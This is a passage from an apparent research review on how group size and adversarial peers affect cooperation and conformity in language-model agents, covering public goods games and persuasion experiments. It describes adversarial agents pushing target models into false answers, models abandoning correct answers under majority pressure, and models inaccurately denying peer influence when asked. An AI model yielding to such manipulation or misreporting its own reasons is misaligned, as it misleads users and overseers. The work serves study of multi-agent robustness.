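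Later experiments found mixed effects of group size. *Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014) describes an online public goods game with either four or forty players. Each player started with $0.10 and received half of the total contributed, whatever the group's size. People in the groups of forty contributed more, but they also had more to gain, since full cooperation would have paid each player $2.00, compared with $0.20 in a group of four. In a companion experiment, people played a Prisoner's Dilemma for many players, another game in which cooperating is costly to the individual, and cooperated less as the group grew.

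Daniele Nosenzo, Simone Quercia and Martin Sefton (2015) found that larger groups contributed more when the return was low but less when it was high. Johannes Diederich, Timo Goeschl and Israel Waichman (2016) recruited members of the general public instead of students and found that, at a fixed return, larger groups contributed more on average.

So people do not seem to respond to the number of players in a single way. Judging by the break-even figures, larger groups may sometimes contribute more at a low return because each player can break even when most of the others contribute nothing. This doesn't explain why the effect should reverse at a high return.

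### AI agents respond to the return

In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same language model play each other for 200 rounds. For each of seven model families, they compared the raw text predictor with a version trained on demonstrations of good answers and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Each agent could see up to forty past rounds. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which agents contributed.

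| Version of the model | Return of 0.8 | Return of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text predictor | 60% | 57% |
| Trained on demonstrations | 43% | 34% |
| Trained further on preferences or rewards | 42% | 31% |

In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) found an effect in the same direction in three commercial models. They kept the group at three players and set the multiplier at 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9, which gives each player a return of about 0.37, 0.67 or 0.97 per unit contributed. Agents cooperated more at higher multipliers, in both English and Vietnamese.

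Doubling a group at a fixed multiplier halves the return, as in the step from 0.8 to 0.4. That alone would probably lower contributions by the trained models in *Coopshift* by about ten percentage points. An experimenter who kept the multiplier fixed could easily mistake this drop for an effect of group size itself.

### Experiments that vary the number of agents

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested by far the largest groups. Three models described strategies for the game and then wrote them as computer programs, which avoided querying a model in every round. Some prompts asked for a collective attitude and others for a selfish one. The programs then played in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. The multiplier was always 2, so the return fell from 0.5 to 0.125, 0.03 and 0.008 as the groups grew.

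In a further simulation, 512 users each chose a model and an attitude, and tended to copy other users who earned more. After 2,000 generations of copying, groups of four achieved 65% of the possible gain from cooperation, while groups of 64 achieved 4%. Every contribution adds the same amount to the total, so these are also the percentages of decisions in which agents contributed. With groups of four, 40% of users still had the collective attitude, compared with 11% with groups of 64.

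This difference is large, but the return also fell by a factor of sixteen. Willis and colleagues suggest another cause: a small group is more likely to consist entirely of cooperators, who then earn well and attract imitators. If half of all users choose the collective attitude, about one in sixteen random groups of four will be all collective, while a group of 64 practically never will be. The programs also came from the same pool at every size, so no model wrote a new strategy for a larger group. The simulation is evidence about which strategies spread when users copy success, but it is poor evidence about whether a larger group makes an agent give less.

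Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, queried 41 open models directly in six games, including a public goods game with two groups of 3, 4, 5, 8 or 10 agents each. Each agent chose how many of its ten tokens to keep, how many to put in its own group's pot and how many to put in a pot shared by both groups. They give a multiplier of 2.0 for the group pot and do not report adjusting it for group size. If it stayed at 2.0, an agent's return on each token it put in that pot fell from 0.67 tokens in groups of three to 0.2 in groups of ten.

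Kumar and colleagues found no credible effect of group size. On a scale where 0 is the best outcome for everyone and 1 is the selfish equilibrium, the estimated effect was −0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.002 to 0. But this estimate combines all six games, including ones about matching the lowest effort and sparing a common resource, so a rise in cooperation in one game could cancel a fall in another. They give no separate estimate for public goods games, and they caution that they tried only a narrow range of sizes. One of their sample prompts also describes a group of 8 in a game of 10 players, which is impossible with two equal groups. If agents received such prompts, they had the wrong figures for calculating their return.

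In one *Coopshift* test, Liu and colleagues also varied group size and return. They used groups of three at returns of 0.47 and 0.73, and groups of five at returns of 0.36 and 0.84, but averaged the results over all four settings. None of these experiments shows how an agent's contributions change when the number of players grows and the return stays the same.

### Experiments with a fixed number of agents

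Most public goods experiments on language models keep the number of players fixed. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses groups of four at a return of 0.4. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also uses groups of four, at returns of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) uses ten agents at a return of 0.3.

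The groups of four and ten that share a return of 0.3 are hard to compare because their experiments also differ in other ways, the same difficulty Bond had with comparing separate conformity experiments. Even the returns may not match. In the description of the four-player game, contributions are multiplied by the *return* and then shared equally. Taken literally, this divides by the number of players twice, so a stated return of 0.3 would give each player only 0.075 per token. The wording is probably just imprecise, but the multiplier and the return are easy to confuse.

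Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran seven agents at a time, but the number sharing a pot could change from round to round. Each agent chose between an institution whose members could reward and punish one another and one without sanctions. Each institution had its own pot and a multiplier of 1.6, so each member's return per token contributed was 0.23 if all seven agents joined the same institution and 0.8 if only two did. Agents running Llama-3.3-70B chose the sanctioning institution almost every time and contributed 18.7 of their 20 tokens on average. Agents running o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, chose it 28% of the time and contributed 5.4 tokens. The o1-mini agents probably often split into two smaller groups with higher returns, so a low return is unlikely to explain why they gave so little. Because the agents chose their own institutions, we can't isolate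 the effect of the number sharing a pot from their contributions.

The human results can't fill this gap. Teo compared models from one family, of 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with people who had played the same ten-round game. People started by contributing about half their tokens and gave less as the rounds went on, while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. If group size affects people partly through what they learn about the other players, models that don't adjust in the same way may respond differently to group size.

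The missing experiment would enlarge the group at a fixed return, but the multiplier in the prompt would then have to grow, from 1.2 to 12 in the earlier example, and so would the payoffs. Language models might react to these larger numbers as well as to the larger group. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five commercial models play a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma and multiplied every payoff by a constant between 0.01 and 1,000. This only changes the game's units and leaves the incentives the same, but cooperation changed substantially, often in opposite directions for different models. Stating the return instead of the multiplier would help, since the sentence "each player receives 0.3 tokens for every token contributed" can stay the same at every group size, but the totals in the game's history would still grow.

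### From contributions to persuasion

The number of persuaders, their share of the target's peers and the size of the group are related in much the same way as the multiplier, the return and the number of players. An experiment modeled on Isaac and Walker's could enlarge the group in two ways, once with the number of persuaders fixed and once with their share fixed, while keeping the same targets and question. If a target starts with two persuaders among four peers, the larger groups would have two among eight and four among eight. Comparing the two can show whether the number or the share better predicts how often the target yields. The comparison also requires a measure of yielding that works equally well for targets with different starting points.

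Replacing members of a fixed-size group changes both the number and the share of each type of member, so the two effects can't be separated. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reports that cooperation in public goods games falls as reasoning models replace GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, and that the remaining GPT-4o agents also cooperate less. Those agents could be responding to the number of reasoning models or to their share of the group. Ko and colleagues' experiment has the same ambiguity, because the number and share of persuaders rise together.

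Only the design of public goods experiments carries over to persuasion, because contributing is a choice under incentives and not a change of belief. A player who understands the rules may give less when the return falls without changing their mind about anything. The experimenter also sets the return, so everyone knows exactly how much a larger group dilutes it. There is no equivalent formula for how much a larger group dilutes a persuader's message, and there may be no dilution at all.

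Agents can also change their beliefs without changing their contributions much. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players had to fill a common pool to a target or risk losing their savings. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which of two strategies paid more on average, and they changed their answer as the risk changed, but their contributions hardly changed. Measuring only contributions would have missed the change in their answers.

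Other players' behaviour can influence an agent even when the agent has nothing to gain by responding. Liu and colleagues told models that they were in the final round of a public goods game, where keeping one's token always pays more, and either showed or hid the record of earlier rounds. Showing it lowered contributions by an average of 16 percentage points in models trained on demonstrations and 12 in those trained further. The effect varied widely between model families. Hiding the record also shortened the prompt, which could itself have affected contributions. The drop resembles influence by example more than calculation, but the experiment measured only what agents did with their tokens, so it doesn't show whether they had come to accept any claim.

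## How can persuasion be compared between groups of different sizes?

The same results can show persuasion getting weaker or stronger as a group grows, depending on which measure the experimenter reports. In an invented example, a target gives a certain wrong answer 10% of the time when alone. In a pair with one persuader who argues for that answer, the target gives it 30% of the time. In a group of ten with one persuader, each of the nine targets gives it 20% of the time.

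The table expresses this invented result in seven ways. A target gives the persuaders' answer with probability p₀ when alone and p in the group. T is the number of targets. As before, k is the number of persuaders and N is the size of the whole group.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | Pair | Group of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change per target | p − p₀ | How much likelier is one target to give the persuaders' answer? | 20 points | 10 points |
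| Extra converts | T × (p − p₀) | How many answers do the persuaders gain in total? | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Change per persuader | (p − p₀) / k | How much does each persuader contribute on average? | 20 points | 10 points |
| Change per unit of persuader share | (p − p₀) / (k/(N−1)) | How large is the change relative to the persuaders' proportion of the target's peers? | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Change per unit of message share | (p − p₀) / (persuaders' messages ÷ all messages) | How large is the change relative to how much of the discussion they write? | 0.4 | 1.0 |
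| Logit shift (L) | ln(p/(1−p)) − ln(p₀/(1−p₀)) | By what factor do the odds change? (The factor is e^L.) | 1.35 | 0.81 |
| Size exponent (t) | L = s × k^t | How quickly do added persuaders lose force? | unknown | unknown |

The exponent is unknown because both groups have one persuader.

### Choosing a measure

The owner of a single agent, wondering whether to let it join a larger discussion, needs the change per target, which halves here. Someone attacking or defending the whole system will care more about extra converts, which rise from 0.2 to 0.9 because the persuader now reaches nine targets. (This average is correct even if the targets influence one another, but the conversions would then tend to come in clusters.)

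The two share measures also rise, but that doesn't mean the persuader has become more persuasive. Its effect on each target halves, while its share of the messages falls further, from a half to a tenth. With one persuader and everyone else a target, the change per unit of persuader share always equals the number of extra converts, because dividing the change per target by a share of 1/(N−1) is the same as multiplying it by the N−1 targets.

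*Believed but Not Said* tested a real case like this example, using pairs of one persuader and one target as well as groups of ten. Each agent spoke once per round, so the persuader wrote half of the messages in a pair and a tenth in a group. The target ended up with the false answer in 45.6% of pairs, as did 39.3% of targets in groups, a difference that was not statistically significant. Almost no agent gave the false answer before the discussion, so nearly all the targets who ended up with it were extra converts. Their number rose from about 0.45 per pair to 3.5 per group, and the change per unit of message share rose from 0.9 to 3.9, although each target was about as easy to persuade in a group as in a pair.

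The change per persuader can mislead in the other direction. In the same experiment's groups of ten, the share of targets that ended up with the false answer was 0.6% without persuaders, 44.8% with one and 60.5% with three. The average change per persuader therefore falls from 44 points with one persuader to 20 with three. An attacker can't use that average to predict the effect of adding persuaders, because the two extra ones added only about 8 points each. They also replaced two targets, so the number of targets converted beyond the 0.6% baseline rose only from 4.0 to 4.2.

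A persuader can send many messages, so some researchers estimate the change per message. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) does this for simulated social networks of 18 to 42 agents. It measures each target's support for a policy from 0 to 1 after every round. When two persuaders argued opposite sides, each message a target received directly from the supporting persuader was associated with a 0.0025 to 0.0055 rise in support, depending on the model. Over ten rounds and about 50 messages, the associated rise totaled 0.16 to 0.26.

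A regression on message counts measures whether targets moved further in rounds when they received more messages, so it can miss a persuader who moves everyone by a similar amount. With only one persuader, the change per message was close to zero, yet 69% to 83% of targets in the four sparser networks moved toward the persuader by at least 0.10. The proportion of targets that move by at least 0.10 can also mislead, because it jumps from 0% to 100% if every target's shift grows from 0.09 to 0.11.

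### Subtracting the answer given alone

All of these measures depend on p₀. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, estimate it by asking a model the same multiple-choice question 100 times alone. They then ask it 100 times with a prompt in which other participants all give the same answer. Their "conformity shift", which is the change per target, is the share of trials in which the model picks the group's answer minus the share in which it picked that answer when asked alone.

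*Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) uses only images that the target model always judges correctly when alone. Because p₀ is zero, the error rate under pressure equals the change, and no subtraction is needed. The results therefore cover only questions that the target starts out answering correctly every time, and a target that starts out unsure may respond to group size differently.

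Experimenters can badly overstate persuasion if they don't subtract the rate at which agents change their answers without seeing their peers' answers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, five copies of GPT-4o answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers re-asked the questions on which the copies disagreed. The agents changed 47% of their answers after seeing their peers' answers and 37% when asked to reconsider without seeing them, a difference of 10 percentage points.

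That net figure of 10% combines changes in both directions. About 21% of answers changed only when the agent saw its peers' answers, and 11% changed only when it didn't. The strict conformity rate, which covers only agents that kept their answers when alone, was 29%. The same experiment therefore gives 47%, 10% or 29% depending on the measure, so comparing one group's 47% with another group's 10% would not show whether size has an effect.

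The wording of the control question also affects how often agents change their answers. On a set of difficult science questions, the agents changed 8.8% of their answers when asked to answer again, but 16.7% when asked to reconsider. A fair baseline uses the same wording and number of rounds as the group condition, and counts only the target's changes to the persuaders' answer.

### Counting time per agent

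In many simulations, agents take turns to reconsider, so a larger group needs more turns to give each agent the same number of chances to change its mind. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, pick one agent at random at each step, show it everyone else's opinions and ask for its own. They run each group until its agents have updated ten times on average, which takes 500 updates in a group of 50 and 10,000 in a group of 1,000.

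If both groups had stopped after 500 updates, the agents in the larger one would have averaged only half an update each. That group would have looked more resistant because about 61% of its agents had not yet been asked to respond.

Counting rounds per agent corrects this, but agents in larger groups still read more messages in each round, so experimenters also need to report the number of messages.

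### Probabilities, logits and ceilings

Percentage points are easy to understand, but a target that already gives the persuaders' answer 95% of the time can move by at most five more. Some of the models that Bellina and colleagues tested came close to giving the wrong answer every time. At that point, adding opponents can barely raise the error rate, so it levels off even if the pressure keeps growing.

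Logits can distinguish effects that look almost equal in percentages near 100%. In one experiment in *Same Contacts, Different Rooms*, a single opponent shifted the small model Granite4.2-3B by 4.6 logits on average, and six opponents shifted it by 12.4. If the model had started evenly split, one opponent would have moved it to 99% and six to 99.9996%. From that starting point, the effect of six opponents is less than one percentage point larger than the effect of one, but it is 2.7 times as large in logits.

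There is some evidence that logits suit these models. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. They varied how many agents held each opinion and found that one formula described most of the responses well. In logits, it is a straight line:

ln(P/(1−P)) = 2β(m + h)

P is the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion, and m is the number of that opinion's supporters minus the number of its opponents, divided by the size of the group. The agent's own leaning is h, and the majority force, β, is how steeply the agent follows the majority. Where the log-odds of P rise linearly with m, raising m by 0.2 always adds 0.4β logits, whatever the agent's leaning. The same step adds many percentage points to P when P is near 50% and few when it is near 0% or 100%.

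Logits also cause problems near 0% and 100%, where tiny differences in how often agents give an answer become large differences in logits. In *Believed but Not Said*, 0.2% of agents gave the false answer before the discussion, and 0.6% gave it after a discussion without persuaders. Switching between these two baselines changes every logit shift by 1.1, about four times the gap between the pair and the group of ten. A baseline of exactly 0% has no logit. Researchers can avoid this by adding half a case to each count, but the result then depends on how many trials they ran.

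The choice of scale also changes the size exponent. With a baseline of 0.6%, fitting s × k^t to the figures for one and three persuaders in *Believed but Not Said* gives an exponent t of about 0.28 in percentage points and 0.11 in logits. Latané and Wolf fitted their human conformity data in percentages, whereas *Same Contacts, Different Rooms* fits its exponents in logits, so the two sets of exponents are not directly comparable.

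Bellina and colleagues also plot the probability of a wrong answer against the number of opponents and summarise a model's whole response as the area under the curve. This works for comparing easy tasks with hard ones, but it doesn't show how that probability changes with group size. A model that jumps to 50% with one opponent and stays there has nearly the same area as one that climbs steadily from 0% to 100% over ten opponents.

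### Averaging before or after the conversion

Because the relation between logits and probabilities is curved, averaging the probabilities of several targets and then converting to logits gives a different result from converting first and then averaging. For example, suppose two targets give the wrong answer 1% and 50% of the time when alone, and a group shifts each of them by 2 logits. Their probabilities rise to 7% and 88%, so the average goes from 25.5% to 47.5%. The shift between those two averages is 0.97 logits, less than half the shift in each target.

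Comparing how far each group's average moves can create a false effect of group size. If a large group contains a wider mix of confident and unsure targets than a small one, its average can move by a different amount even when every individual responds in the same way. Calculating each target's shift on each question before averaging avoids the problem.

The same thing happens when a single agent attends several meetings. One can calculate its probability in each meeting and average those, or average the logits and convert once. *Same Contacts, Different Rooms*, which reorganises the same contacts between agents into meetings of different sizes, shows that the two results can differ by at most

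(√3/36) × variance of the agent's logits across its meetings

or about 0.048 times the variance. For three of its six models, the average variance was between 0.25 and 0.88, which limits the gap to about 4 percentage points. For the other three it was between 7 and 14, so the limit is over 30 points. The actual gap can be much smaller, because errors on either side of an even split can cancel out.

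### Telling number from share

Comparing the three groups suggested earlier, which are modeled on public goods experiments, can show whether influence depends on the number of persuaders or their share. In group A, two of the target's four peers are persuaders; in group B, two of eight; and in group C, four of eight.

Suppose the persuaders shift the target by 1 logit in group A. The table gives the values each measure would take in groups A, B and C, in that order, under three hypotheses.

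| Influence is proportional to | Logit shift | Shift per persuader | Shift per unit of share | Shift divided by √k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of persuaders | 1, 1, 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 4, 4 | 0.71, 0.71, 1 |
| Persuader share | 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 2, 2, 2 | 0.71, 0.35, 0.5 |
| Square root of the number | 1, 1, 1.41 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.35 | 2, 4, 2.83 | 0.71, 0.71, 0.71 |

Under each hypothesis, a different measure is the same in all three groups. If influence is proportional to the number of persuaders, k, that measure is the shift per persuader. If influence is proportional to their share of the group, it is the shift per unit of share. If influence grows as a power of their number, k^t, it is the shift divided by k^t, here with t = 0.5.

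If only the number of persuaders matters, the logit shift itself stays the same from A to B, even if each added persuader has less effect. If only the share matters, the shift stays the same from A to C, whatever the shape of the curve. The shift per persuader falls from A to C under the share hypothesis, but it also falls under the square-root hypothesis, where the share has no effect, so a fall is weaker evidence for the share hypothesis than it seems.

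Influence could also depend on both. A formula that covers all of these cases is

L = s × k^t / (N − 1)^u

If u = 0, the shift depends only on the number of persuaders, and if u = t, it depends only on their share of the peers. If u is between 0 and t, adding peers without adding persuaders reduces the shift, but by less than if only the share mattered. Going from A to B doubles the number of peers and divides the shift by 2^u, while going from B to C doubles the number of persuaders and multiplies the shift by 2^t. The three groups are therefore enough to estimate both exponents, and a fourth would test the formula.

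In the invented example, the number of peers rises from one to nine and the logit shift falls from 1.35 to 0.81, so u is about 0.23. The shift would have stayed at 1.35 if only the number of persuaders mattered, and it would have fallen to 0.15 if influence were proportional to their share. Because k never changes, the example doesn't determine t, so it is still compatible with a share hypothesis in which t is also 0.23.

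The formula treats all added peers alike, so it suits experiments in which the bystanders behave the same way at every group size. If bystanders argue for the target's side, they also influence the target, and u would then measure their persuasiveness together with any dilution. Running the test in percentage points also risks ceiling effects, because targets close to 100% will show almost no change from A to B or from A to C, whichever hypothesis is true.

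Researchers should report both the number of persuaders and their share of the group, and specify which agents the share is calculated from. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo and colleagues add 35 agents that never change their opinion to 50 ordinary ones. They report the number added as 70% of the number of ordinary agents, but the added agents make up only 41% of the combined group. One comparison in *Same Contacts, Different Rooms* goes from two opponents and one ally to six opponents and three allies. The opponents are two-thirds of the target's peers both times, but if the target is counted on its own side, their share of the whole group rises from 50% to 60%. A description such as "six persuaders among nine peers" lets a reader work out either share.

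## Does an AI agent yield more often as more agents oppose it?

Usually it does. Most of the models in the experiments below give a wrong answer more often when more of their peers do, and some go from almost never being wrong to almost always being wrong. The models differ in how many opponents it takes to sway them and in whether the last few opponents make much difference.

### Up to ten wrong answers

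Bellina and colleagues ran the closest imitation of Asch's experiments on group size. They tested twelve openly downloadable models that read both images and text and have about 3 to 34 billion parameters. Each image shows a reference item and two candidates, A and B, and the model has to pick the candidate that matches the reference in line length, square colour or number of dots in a box. The prompt also lists replies from up to ten earlier "participants", all of them wrong. Each reply uses one of ten short wordings, such as "I think the answer is B", and gives no argument.

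For each model and task, the researchers used 100 images that the model always judged correctly when alone. Two of the smaller models couldn't meet that standard on the line or dot tasks, so only the colour task covers all twelve models.

Every model gave more wrong answers under pressure. For most of them, the error rate rose with little or no levelling off as the number of opponents grew, and some ended up wrong nearly every time. A few of the larger models levelled off at three or four opponents, as Asch's students did. The task made little difference. Qwen2.5 32B, for example, produced nearly the same curve on all three tasks.

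The rate at which Asch's students agreed with the majority levelled off at about 35%, far below the rate for the most compliant models. Averaging may explain part of this gap. Asch's figure combines students who never agreed with the majority and students who nearly always did, so it would stay well below 100% even if many students had a tipping point. A single model's curve is more like the record of one student tested many times, so a model that ends near 100% is better compared with Asch's most compliant students than with his average.

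Bellina and colleagues consider their results consistent with social impact theory, but they did not fit the theory's power law to the data. The law requires diminishing returns, so neither a steady rise nor a curve that flattens only as it nears the 100% ceiling is enough to confirm it.

The theory's other two factors, strength and immediacy, also affected conformity. Models conformed more when the prompt called the opponents scientists, judges or policemen, and less when it called them kids or chatbots. Strong sources raised conformity by about 15% on average compared with opponents called only "participants". Opponents who shared the model's assigned nationality, ethnicity or arbitrary group letter had up to about 60% more influence than outsiders. Opponents described as close by, or as having just replied, had up to about 30% more influence than distant ones.

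Most models also conformed more when the prompt said that the other participants would see their answer. The difference was nearly 20% for Gemma3 27B, but Qwen2.5 32B showed no significant effect.

All of these comparisons use the area under the curve from zero to ten opponents. They show that a panel of scientists has more influence overall, but not whether each added scientist adds more influence than each added stranger. Social impact theory predicts that each scientist would add more, because it multiplies the strength of the opponents by their number.

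The same researchers made the tasks harder by bringing the wrong option closer to the right one in ten steps. On the colour task, Qwen2.5 32B conformed more as the task got harder (a rank correlation of 0.97), even though it judged every image correctly when alone. Across all the models, difficulty predicted conformity on each task, but a model's confidence in the right answer did not.

The result about confidence is weaker than it looks because Bellina and colleagues measured confidence by the raw score of the correct letter, while the probability of an answer depends on the gap between the two letters' scores. A model that gives both letters a high score would count as confident by this measure but may be close to changing its answer.

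### Replacing honest peers with adversaries

An agent's peers often disagree with one another. Ko and colleagues tested such mixed groups by replacing the target's five honest peers with adversaries, one at a time. Every peer gave a one-sentence reason for its answer, and the adversaries all defended the same wrong option. In the main experiment, the target and its peers all ran the same model. The prompt told the target to base its answer on the peers' responses, which probably made it follow them more often.

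The researchers tested six models on questions about social stereotypes, academic subjects and the use of software tools. The table shows accuracy on 2,836 of the stereotype questions. Each describes two people of different gender identities but gives too little information to tell which of them the question is about, so the right answer is that it is unknown.

| Target's model | Alone | 0 adversaries | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
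|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.9% | 97.9% | 91.4% | 78.1% | 61.2% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.3% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 93.7% | 56.5% | 7.4% |
| Gemma3 12B | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.2% | 81.0% | 35.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.9% | 95.2% | 94.8% | 88.9% | 61.0% | 16.7% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.9% | 97.4% | 97.8% | 96.3% | 82.7% | 38.3% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 95.5% | 97.5% | 96.8% | 92.7% | 67.8% | 48.9% | 42.2% |

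One adversary made little difference to any of the models. Ko and colleagues say the collapse comes with three adversaries, when they become a majority. On these questions, though, the third adversary caused the largest single drop only for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The fourth caused the largest drop for Gemma3 12B and the two GPT models, and the fifth for the two Qwen models. Claude's curve is also the only one that has nearly flattened by the end.

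OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, showed a similar pattern when it faced GPT-4o adversaries on the equivalent questions about race. Its accuracy fell from 98.6% with two adversaries to 66.8% with three and 27.8% with five.

Other questions give enough information to identify the right person. This helped GPT-4o, which answered 39% of the gender questions correctly against a full set of adversaries, compared with 17% when the answer was unknown. But two adversaries cut Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on these questions from 83% to 65%, whereas two had almost no effect on its accuracy in the table. Qwen2.5 14B was also less accurate on these questions when alone, which fits Bellina and colleagues' finding that harder tasks produce more conformity. On university-level science and engineering questions with ten options, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 54% with five honest peers to 20% with five adversaries.

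The shape of these curves depends on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or logits. In the table, Qwen2.5 7B loses 2 percentage points with the first adversary and 31 with the fifth. In logits, the first adversary has the larger effect, a shift of 3.0 compared with 1.3 for the fifth. The total shift in logits grows roughly as k^0.6, where k is the number of adversaries, which is close to Latané's square-root law. A few more mistakes at the start would have changed this exponent noticeably, because the model gave only 3 wrong answers with no adversaries and 59 with one.

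No such law fits GPT-4o. The first two adversaries together shifted it by only 0.4 logits, but the third shifted it by 1.7 and the fourth by 2.0. De Marzo and colleagues' straight line, in which each swap of a supporter for an opponent moves the logit equally, doesn't describe this well either. (Averages over thousands of questions can hide a straight line on each one.)

An accelerating loss can be compatible with diminishing returns, because each new adversary replaces an honest peer. Latané and Wolf's rule for divided groups divides the opponents' impact by that of the target's own side. With k adversaries among six agents and an exponent of 0.5, the pressure is √(k/(6 − k)). It rises from 0.45 with one adversary to 0.71, 1.00, 1.41 and 2.24 with five, so the last replacement adds the most.

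Ko and colleagues also compared adding adversaries with making them more capable or having them write more. Against three adversaries on the stereotype questions, Qwen2.5 14B was right 79% of the time when the adversaries ran on the smaller Qwen2.5 7B, and 69% when they also ran on Qwen2.5 14B. When a single adversary wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, the target's accuracy fell by about 10 points on the questions that gave enough information to answer.

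They conclude that a long argument can do as much damage as extra adversaries. But on the same questions, adding a second one-sentence adversary lowered the target's score by 16 to 18 points. That adversary also replaced an honest peer, so the comparison is not quite fair to the single adversary with a long argument.

### Majorities of three to six

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice questions that require reasoning or an understanding of language. The model being tested answers each question after reading answers that the researchers wrote for six other players, who have names such as Mary and John. The model's conformity rate is the share of questions that it answered correctly alone but gets wrong after reading the players' answers. When all six players were wrong, this rate was 95% for Qwen2-7B, 24% for GPT-4o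 and 9% for Llama3.1-70B.

The conformity rate can be misleading because it counts every new mistake, including any the model would have made if it were simply asked again. Llama3.1-70B had a conformity rate of 9%, yet on balance it moved away from its peers' answers. Its overall accuracy rose from 64% to 74% when it read six wrong answers, and fell from 64% to 45% when it read six correct ones.

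To test the effect of majority size, Weng and colleagues kept the six players and had three, four, five or all six agree, with the rest dissenting. The simplest version has one round of answers and picks the players in the majority at random. A larger majority had a substantial effect on Qwen2-72B and very little on Llama3-70B. Even six wrong players lowered Llama3-70B's accuracy by only 2 points, so varying their number could make little difference.

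Other versions include earlier rounds. In one, the majority answers correctly for five rounds and then gives a wrong answer in the last. GPT-4o's conformity rate in that last round rose from 17% when three players formed the majority to 38% when all six did.

Another version reverses this, so that the majority was wrong in the past and is now right. The target therefore makes a mistake when it rejects what most players are now saying. Llama3-70B's rate of mistakes rose from 33% with three previously wrong players to 70% with six, the largest effect of size that the researchers report in their main text. The increase shows that the model distrusted players more when more of them had a bad record, so it is poor evidence that the model yields more often when more agents oppose it.

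Asking models why they changed their answers doesn't settle how much the group influenced them. Weng and colleagues interviewed models about questions where their answers had changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, after they read the players' answers. Llama3-70B reported being influenced in 63% of these cases, GPT-4o in 7% and Qwen2-72B in 3%. Some of the denials may be accurate, because some cases came from the reversed version, in which the model had rejected the group's answer.

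### Debates between unequal sides

In *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o to stay neutral while other models debated five contested issues, including universal basic income and the death penalty. GPT-4o, the target of persuasion, therefore had no assigned position to give up. After each of three turns, it chose the most persuasive debater.

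When two proponents faced one opponent of equal ability, GPT-4o sided with the proponents in 63.5% of turns. When the proponents were outnumbered two to one, it did so in 39.4%. In a second pair of scenarios, designed for weaker debaters, the figures were 72.1% and 42.2%. Averaging the two scenarios in each pair largely cancels out GPT-4o's own leanings on the issues, because each side is in the majority once. GPT-4o sided with the larger group in an average of 62% of turns in the first pair and 65% in the second.

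These figures are slightly below chance. GPT-4o had to name one of three debaters, two of whom were on the larger side, so a random pick would have favoured that side 67% of the time. The larger side won more often, but these figures give no evidence that having a colleague made a debater more persuasive.

Choi and colleagues also tried ratios of four to one and eight to one. Support for the larger side kept rising, more clearly when the debaters ran on GPT-3.5-turbo than on the more capable GPT-4o-mini. Random choice would also have raised support, to 80% and 89%, so the increase alone doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini was conforming.

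The debaters' quality affected the results more than chance can explain. One debater running on a stronger model won about 62% of the choices against two debaters on a weaker model, compared with the 33% expected from random choices.

### What one dissenter does

In Asch's experiment, one ally reduced errors to a quarter of their previous rate. The results for AI agents are much less consistent. Bellina and colleagues found something like the human effect in Qwen2.5 32B on the colour task. The model gave far fewer wrong answers when one in five replies was correct, and an even split almost eliminated the group's effect.

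Weng and colleagues suggest, based on their BenchForm results, that a single dissenter can increase conformity. When five of the six previously reliable players gave a wrong answer and the sixth gave the right one, Qwen2-72B's conformity rate was about 40%, compared with 30% when all six were wrong. Llama3.1-405B's rate rose from 15% to 30%.

A simpler explanation is the players' histories. In this version, the dissenter had been wrong in all the earlier rounds in which the other five had been right. A target that remembers this has a reason to treat the dissenter's support for an answer as evidence against it, even when the answer is correct.

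*LLMs Trust Their Own*, an experiment from September 2026, found that the effect of an ally depended on the ally's group. It gave twelve open text models nine kinds of task and always showed them the answers of seven peers, each just a letter. The prompt assigned the target model to a group, such as "Group Blue", and the peers had group labels too.

When all seven peers belonged to the target's group and gave the same wrong answer, the target adopted that answer 16.7% of the time. The rate was 16.4% when one of the seven was replaced by a peer from the same group who gave the correct answer, and 21.4% when the correct peer came from the other group. A correct peer from the other group seems to have made the right answer less attractive to the target, as the unreliable dissenter may have done in BenchForm.

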